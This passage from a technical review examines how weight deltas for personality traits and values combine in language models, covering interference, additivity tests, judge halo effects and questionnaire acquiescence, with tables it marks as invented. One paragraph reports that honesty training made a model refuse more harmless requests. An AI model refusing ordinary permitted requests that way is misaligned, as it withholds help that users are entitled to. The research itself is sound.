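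Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored each reply by the rank correlation between the values it expressed and the user's own ranking. The unmodified model scored 0.131. Adapters alone reached 0.377, about the same as a prompt built from the same selection (0.372), and the adapters and prompt together reached 0.522. For Big Five profiles, prompts clearly beat a plain sum of deltas, so adapters compare better with prompting for values than for personality. But these results don't show that the two adapters combined cleanly, because the main comparison didn't compare the pair with either adapter alone. They had the most trouble with power, achievement and similar values, which they attribute to the model's cautious, prosocial defaults.

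Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, trained deltas for rankings of values instead of single values. They used 12,000 two-option dilemmas that set honesty against justice, justice against autonomy, or autonomy against honesty. With the trained adapters, the 1- and 3-billion-weight Llama-3.2 models chose the favoured side with over 90% accuracy on 60 dilemmas written by people.

Subtracting a whole delta to reverse its ranking produced garbage, because this also reversed the model's newly learned ability to answer in the right format. The researchers therefore estimated the format part by averaging two deltas with opposite rankings, which cancels the preference. They removed the format part from the delta they wanted to reverse, subtracted the remainder from the model, and added the format part back. After a search for the best two scales, the reversed 3-billion-weight models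 kept at least 97% of the accuracy of directly trained ones, except on one ranking in Hindi.

Chaining failed, however. Combining the deltas for "honesty over justice" and "justice over autonomy" gave nearly random choices between honesty and autonomy. If honesty, justice and autonomy had their own directions a, b and c in the weights, the deltas would be a − b and b − c, and their sum would be a − c, the preference for honesty over autonomy that the researchers wanted. If a, b and c were also orthogonal and equally long, the two deltas would be 120 degrees apart. Agarwal and Choudhury instead found that the preference parts were nearly orthogonal, which counts against one reusable direction per value. But if the adapters began from different random matrices, the angles would be near 90 degrees whatever they had learned.

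The activations look more orderly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moral foundations, the broad categories such as care and fairness into which one psychological theory sorts moral judgments, have distinct directions in activations. These directions emerge in pre-training and are arranged much as people perceive the foundations. The weights may not be arranged the same way, since the 134-adapter project found adapters with unrelated weights and similar effects on activations.

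### Testing deltas against the circle

The test proposed for the Big Five would also work here, with one adapter for each of the 19 values and distances around the circle in place of human trait correlations. There are no low-pole adapters to subtract, so a researcher would subtract the average adapter instead. If the adapters follow the circle, neighbouring values will have the highest of the 171 pairwise cosines and opposite values the lowest. The adapters from Poole and Jahanbakhsh would probably show some opposition just because of their training pairs, since the same scenario can train the power adapter to prefer the power answer over the universalism answer and the universalism adapter to prefer the reverse. Using rejected answers that express no particular value would avoid this.

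### Interference and disagreement

A low score for one value after a merge has two possible causes. One delta may interfere with another inside the network, which a better merge could reduce. The two values may also call for different answers to the same question, and no merge can remove that disagreement. Agarwal and Choudhury include such disagreement in their definition of a dilemma, where any choice sacrifices one value for the other.

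Deltas can disagree even when they add perfectly. Suppose the unmodified model is equally likely to tell the user with the job offer to go or to stay. An achievement delta multiplies the odds of "go" by four, raising its probability to 80%, and a family-care delta divides them by four, lowering it to 20%. With both deltas, the odds return to even, so the user gets the same advice as from the unmodified model, although neither delta has interfered with the other. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that values in tension may partly cancel, and they suggest scales that depend on the context.

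Running the single-delta models on each question before merging would separate the two causes, interference and disagreement. If both recommend going and the merged model recommends staying, the deltas interfere. If the single-delta models disagree, the merged model's answer mainly reflects which delta had the stronger effect. Open questions also allow compromises, such as going for a year, which two-option dilemmas rule out.

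Much of the conflict that Yang and colleagues found looks avoidable by this standard. They conclude that training for honesty and training for harmlessness weaken each other. On Mistral, honesty training raised the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 78% to 84%, but lowered the share of harmless requests it answered from 75% to 61%. Honesty doesn't require a model to refuse harmless questions, so this drop is a side effect of the training, not a conflict between the two values. DELLA, which drops small changes more often than large ones, more than doubled the share of harmless requests that Llama answered and did not make its other replies less safe, so those two aims are compatible for most requests.

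Training one model on a mixture of the data for each value helps estimate how much a better merge could recover, because a single training run has no separate deltas to interfere with each other. Mistral scored 65.2 for honesty after honesty training alone, 62.1 after training on the best mixture and 61.0 after the plain sum of deltas. Mixed training therefore lost 3.1 of the 4.2 points that the plain sum lost, even without merging. But honesty examples were only part of the mixture, so dilution may explain that loss as well as disagreement between the values does.

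When the values themselves conflict, the deltas' scales determine which one takes priority. A fixed sum applies the same priority to every user and question, and a delta with a stronger effect can take priority by accident. The selection step in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method makes the priority explicit by taking it from the user's own profile. Such conflicts may be rare in ordinary use. Among 10,000 opening requests to a chatbot, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 that asked for personal advice, 23 of which contained a conflict between values. This count leaves out conflicts in other kinds of request or later in a conversation. Interference, however, could affect any reply the merged model gives.

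## Testing whether combined traits stay distinct

A single trait score rarely reveals interference, because a merged model can reach the intended agreeableness with help from its extraversion delta. A proper test scores every trait in several related models. A reasonable definition of distinct traits has three parts:

- Selectivity: each delta moves its own trait more than any other trait.
- Additivity: a delta has the same effect whichever other deltas the model contains.
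- Recognisability: a rater who doesn't know which deltas a model contains can tell the combinations apart from the replies.

A merge can have some of these properties without the others. Two deltas that raise extraversion and agreeableness by almost the same amounts can add perfectly and still produce models that raters can't tell apart. Raters can also tell models apart by something unrelated to the traits, such as reply length.

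### Four models for two traits

The smallest useful experiment for extraversion and agreeableness compares four models: the unmodified one, one with each delta, and one with both. Each delta has the same scale in the merged model as it has alone. All four answer the same everyday requests, none of them from the training data, and a judge scores every reply from 1 to 7 on all five traits without knowing which model wrote it. These scores are invented:

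| Model (invented scores) | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Extraversion delta | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Agreeableness delta | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Both, additive prediction | 5.9 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Both, measured | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Gap | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

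The predicted score is the unmodified model's score plus the change from each delta. For agreeableness, that is 4.6 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 6.2.

Both deltas are selective on their own. The extraversion delta raises extraversion by 1.6 points and changes no other trait by more than 0.4. It is less selective when added to the model that already has the agreeableness delta, where it raises extraversion by 1.3 points and lowers conscientiousness by 0.8. Its effect on extraversion is then less than twice its largest side effect, compared with four times when it is used alone.

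The gap has a length of 0.53 points over the five traits, which is 20% of the predicted change. To see whether that could be noise, write it out as

gap = both − extraversion only − agreeableness only + unmodified

If the four averages have independent errors and repeated judging gives each a standard error of 0.1, the gap on one trait has a standard error of 0.2. Noise alone would then typically produce a gap of √5 × 0.2, or about 0.45, across all five traits. Even if the effects added perfectly, a gap of 0.53 or more would appear in about one experiment in five. The invented result is therefore consistent with both additivity and a real loss of 0.4 points in conscientiousness.

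Real judges may be noisier. In the 134-adapter project, which found a median gap of 53%, the judge's error was between 0.11 and 0.21 points depending on the trait. The persona-curvature wiki also reports that when the judge scored 60 answers a second time, its two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91 for conscientiousness but only 0.76 for extraversion. Roughly a quarter of the variation in single extraversion scores was therefore due to the judge's own inconsistency.

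One can compute the gap separately for each prompt and take the standard error from the spread of those gaps, which includes the variation between prompts that repeated judging misses. If 24 prompts give a standard error of 0.2 points, detecting a true gap of 0.2 points 80% of the time would take about 190 prompts.

### The same pair on Qwen

The 134-adapter project has real scores for three of the four models, because its ten Big Five adapters for Qwen3.5-4B include high extraversion and high agreeableness. The persona-curvature wiki gives each effect as a percentage of the room left on the scale. Converted to points, the figures give this prediction for the merged model:

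| | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4.12 | 4.68 | 5.59 | 4.59 | 5.57 |
| Change from extraversion adapter | +1.84 | +0.90 | −1.61 | −0.43 | −1.28 |
| Change from agreeableness adapter | +0.20 | +1.39 | −1.19 | +0.46 | −1.23 |
| Additive prediction | 6.16 | 6.97 | 2.79 | 4.62 | 3.06 |

The predicted agreeableness is 6.97 on a scale that ends at 7. Almost any measured score would fall short, and the shortfall would look like interference. Testing the pair at half strength would avoid this problem because the predicted agreeableness would then be about 5.8.

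Conscientiousness would fall by 2.8 points, more than either intended trait would rise. So even a perfectly additive merge of these two adapters would not produce an outgoing, kind and otherwise normal model. Additivity is useful mainly because it makes such side effects predictable.

### How to count selectivity

Whether an adapter appears selective can depend on the unit of measurement. Eight of the ten Qwen adapters move their own trait most when change is measured as a percentage of the room left on the scale, but only six clearly do when it is measured in points. The high-openness adapter uses 68% of the room left for openness, which is only 0.97 points, and lowers conscientiousness by 1.61 points. The low-extraversion adapter moves emotional stability more than extraversion by percentage, but in points the two changes are equal at about 0.65.

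Points don't account for how hard it is to raise a score that is already high, and percentages exaggerate small changes near the top of the scale. It is probably best to report both, along with whether the lead over the largest side effect exceeds the noise. For example, the high-neuroticism adapter passes by percentage, but its lead is 26% to 22%, measured on 24 answers.

A weak effect can also be explained wrongly. The ten adapters for high-conscientiousness adjectives had an average effect of zero on conscientiousness. The researchers first attributed this to a ceiling effect, since unmodified Qwen already scores 5.6. According to the persona-curvature wiki, a single adapter trained on the whole trait later raised the score by 35% of the remaining distance to the maximum, so the ceiling was only part of the cause.

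### Asking a blind rater

To test whether the traits are recognisable, one can mix the replies from the four models and ask a rater whether the writer of each reply is unusually outgoing and whether the writer is unusually kind. A rater who guesses gets both answers right 25% of the time. With 24 replies from each model, accuracy above about 34% would be better than chance. If the rater often labels the merged model's replies as kind but not outgoing, the extraversion delta has lost strength.

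The rater might rely on a style that all the deltas share, such as first-person speech or a lack of formatting. A fifth model with a trait-free control adapter, like the one Baines and colleagues trained, would reveal this. If the rater also calls that model outgoing, some of the apparent extraversion comes from the training recipe.

Generation settings can distort any of these comparisons. In the 134-adapter project, Qwen's chat template turned on step-by-step reasoning by default, and Personality in weight space's *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both* reports that this silently invalidated three steering runs. For the ten Big Five adapters, the researchers regenerated the unmodified model's 24 answers and confirmed that they matched an earlier run exactly, which is an easy check to copy. They also excluded the strongest doses from the additivity test because the model repeated itself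 word for word on most prompts at those doses, and damaged text can look very distinct.

### All 32 profiles

With five traits, the four-model design expands to all 32 profiles. The effect of the extraversion deltas on any score is its average over the 16 extraverted profiles minus its average over the 16 introverted ones. Repeating this for every trait and score gives a five-by-five table, with the intended effects on the diagonal and the side effects elsewhere.

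If trait effects add, the effect of extraversion is the same among agreeable profiles as among disagreeable ones. Testing this for all ten pairs of traits on each of the five scores takes 50 comparisons, and two or three will probably pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance.

The larger design is also more precise because every profile contributes to every estimate. If each model's average score has a standard error of 0.1, the standard error of the interaction between two traits is 0.07, compared with 0.2 in the four-model experiment. If interactions among three or more traits are negligible, half the profiles, the 16 with an even number of low poles, are enough to estimate all the side effects and pairwise interactions.

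All 32 profiles include deltas, so any component the deltas share affects every profile equally and cancels in these comparisons. The experiment therefore also needs the unmodified model as a baseline. If the 32 profiles average one point less conscientious than the baseline, the shared component is a likely cause, although low-pole deltas that are stronger than their high-pole counterparts would have the same effect.

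A rater can't sensibly choose among 32 labels but can guess high or low for each of the five traits. Someone who is right 90% of the time on each trait, with independent errors, gets the whole profile right 59% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guessing.

### When one impression colours every score

All these calculations assume that the judge scores each trait separately. Human raters often don't. Someone who likes a person tends to rate that person as kind, reliable and clever all at once, which psychologists call the halo effect. If the judge had the same habit, its scores would show side effects that aren't in the replies.

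Batch scoring makes a halo effect more likely, where the judge's impression of one trait affects its scores for others. The 134-adapter project's judge scored 1,260 answers in 210 calls, or six answers per call, with five scores for each answer. Scoring one trait per call would be slower but would remove one source of the effect. One can also measure the halo in advance by writing replies that are outgoing but neither kind nor unkind and checking how far the judge's agreeableness score moves.

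There are signs that extraversion and agreeableness are hard to tell apart. The second-largest direction of variation among the 134 adapters has a cosine of 0.81 with the project's extraversion axis, but the judge scored its effect as agreeableness, according to *Factors and axes*, another page of the project's wiki. The researchers left the disagreement unresolved. Either the judge mistakes outgoing replies for kind ones, or this direction makes the model kinder even though its weights resemble the extraversion axis.

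A second measure helps with the low-extraversion adapter. Its replies scored as calm, which could be a halo effect. But among the 134 adapters, its closest neighbour in weight space is the one for "unexcitable", a marker of emotional stability. This suggests that it did learn calmness, probably because the teacher wrote its quiet characters as calm.

### What the human check covers

Sun and colleagues had ten people check GPT-4o's interview scores. The ten first attended a workshop where they took the Big Five Inventory, discussed their results and received definitions of each trait. Their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92, which is good evidence that GPT-4o can score a trait from an answer to a question about that trait.

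The check doesn't cover side effects, because GPT-4o's instructions name and define one trait, and the answers come from questions about that same trait. It therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o can score agreeableness correctly in an ordinary reply that happens to be outgoing.

The 0.92 figure also wouldn't show whether the judge scored every answer too high, and it depends on how much the answers vary. Sun and colleagues don't say whether the 400 answers they checked came from merged models, whose traits are weaker than those of the fully trained ones. If the merged models' answers had half the spread, the same judging errors would lower the figure to about 0.76.

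The scoring scale also affects how closely a model judge's ratings match people's. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared human and model ratings on three scales over six benchmarks. Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, and it varied substantially with the scale even when the raters within each group agreed well with one another. So a judge that scores consistently may still differ from people. The personality studies use scales of 1 to 5, −4 to 4, 1 to 7 and 0 to 100, which is another reason not to compare their side effects directly.

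### Questionnaires and the habit of agreeing

Asking the model about itself avoids the judge but introduces a different bias, acquiescence. Some people, and apparently some models, agree with almost any statement. Agreeing raises the trait score on 28 of the 44 items in the Big Five Inventory and lowers it on the other 16. Personality in weight space reports that unmodified Qwen3.5-4B, rating the items from 1 to 5, averaged 4.64 on the first group and 2.88 on the second. Its overall average was 4.00, where 3 is neutral.

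The habit affects some traits more than others. Openness has eight items of the first type and only two of the second, so a model that strongly agreed with everything would score 4.2 for openness, 3.5 for extraversion and neuroticism, and 3.2 for agreeableness and conscientiousness. A delta that only made the model more compliant would therefore seem to raise openness. Averaging each type of item separately and then weighting the two averages equally fixes this, since the same model would score 3 on every trait.

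Human answers need a similar correction. Schimmack's model of how people answer the inventory has seven independent factors, the Big Five and two for response style, one of which is acquiescence. Even without response-style effects, a trait's questionnaire score isn't a pure measure of the trait. As Replication Index's *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019) explains, the five factors are independent by design, but the scores psychologists use to measure them are correlated.

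In the 134-adapter project, the inventory barely detected the effects of training. The difference in scores between adapters for adjectives at the high and low ends of each trait was statistically significant only for extraversion, where it was about 0.05 on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1. For openness and agreeableness, the difference was slightly in the wrong direction. With a questionnaire this insensitive, a test of selectivity would mostly measure noise.

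Questions about situations may work better. Inspect Evals, a library of model tests, describes TRAIT as 8,000 multiple-choice questions that expand two human questionnaires into real-world scenarios. Choosing between courses of action leaves less room for simply agreeing. All ten adapters that Baines and colleagues trained on Llama shifted its TRAIT answers as well as its behaviour. However, the two projects used different models and recipes, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two tests.

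Other models can also rate a model's traits. Huang and Hadfi (2025) had observer models play a family member, friend or coworker of the model under test, talk with it, and then rate its Big Five traits. These ratings matched human judgments better than the model's self-ratings did.

The wording of any test can change its result. Ma and colleagues show that, in one case, equivalent questions gave different neuroticism scores. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied how prompts that describe a person change a model's answers. They fitted multipliers for how strongly training amplifies each personal attribute's effect, then tried to reuse them after rewording the prompts. In all six pairs of models they tested this way, fitting new multipliers predicted answers better than rescaling the old ones. The correlations between old and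 new multipliers were 0.97 to 0.99, but fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 after the researchers subtracted the average that all the multipliers shared.

These effects come from prompts, and deltas may be more stable. Still, a table of side effects from one set of 24 prompts should be repeated with new prompts, and the comparison should be made after removing any shift common to all the deltas.

### The multitrait-multimethod table

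Psychologists met the same difficulty long ago. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and correlating everything with everything. Their multitrait-multimethod table separates what a trait contributes to a score from what the method contributes. This version has two traits, two methods and invented correlations across the 32 profiles:

| Invented correlations | Extraversion, judge | Agreeableness, judge | Extraversion, questionnaire |
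|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, judge | 0.60 | | |
| Extraversion, questionnaire | 0.55 | 0.20 | |
| Agreeableness, questionnaire | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The judge's and the questionnaire's scores agree fairly well on each trait, with correlations of 0.55 for extraversion and 0.50 for agreeableness. These correlations should be higher than any between different traits. They are higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (0.20 and 0.15), but lower than the 0.60 correlation between the judge's extraversion and agreeableness scores.

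The 32 profiles make this easier to interpret than the usual human data, because the two traits would be uncorrelated if the deltas were clean and the scores accurate. A real side effect should appear in both measures, so the 0.15 and 0.20 roughly indicate its size. The rest of the 0.60 probably comes from the judge's halo effect, and much of the questionnaire's 0.45 could come from acquiescence. This reasoning fails if the judge and the questionnaire have the same bias, which is a real risk when language models supply both sets of scores.

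A full table for five traits and two methods has 45 correlations. *Personality in weight space* reports five of them, the correlations between judge and inventory scores for each trait across 100 adapters. They are 0.40 for extraversion, 0.32 for conscientiousness, 0.23 for emotional stability once its sign is matched to neuroticism, 0.04 for openness and −0.15 for agreeableness. The inventory would be a poor second method for an experiment on extraversion and agreeableness, because its agreeableness scores don't correlate positively with the judge's.

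### Which checks the studies ran

The three main studies of adding personality deltas ran different checks. The entries for *Persona Cartography* follow the summary that its authors published.

| | Sun and colleagues | *Persona Cartography* | 134-adapter project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged models | 128 per method, five deltas each | Two trait pairs scored for personality, plus five-adapter sums tested on knowledge | Ten mixtures of two or three axes, four doses each |
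| Merge methods | Plain sum, TIES, DARE | Plain sum | Plain sum |
| Selectivity | Each trait against its own scale only | All ten single adapters, on five traits | Single adapters and axes, on five traits |
| Additivity | No | One pair, without a figure for the gap | Yes, with a noise estimate |
| Recognisability | No | No | No |
| Check on the judge | 400 answers against ten people | Calibration against a human-validated panel | Repeated judging |
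| General ability | Instruction-following | Knowledge test | Excluded doses that made the text loop |

The recognisability row is empty, although recognisability is the closest to what a user would notice. Sun and colleagues asked ten people to compare models, but these were image-reading models with opposite poles of a single trait, and the people were asked which one liked a photograph more.

None of the three papers gives a full cross-trait table for a TIES or DARE merge. Yang and colleagues come closest, reporting separate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scores for both methods. But their merges targeted all three goals at once, so the scores don't show which delta changed which score. For personality, filling in the missing tables may not require new models. Sun and colleagues could estimate the side effects by fitting their existing TIES and DARE scores to the five scales, and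 could estimate the interactions by adding the scales' ten pairwise products to the fit.
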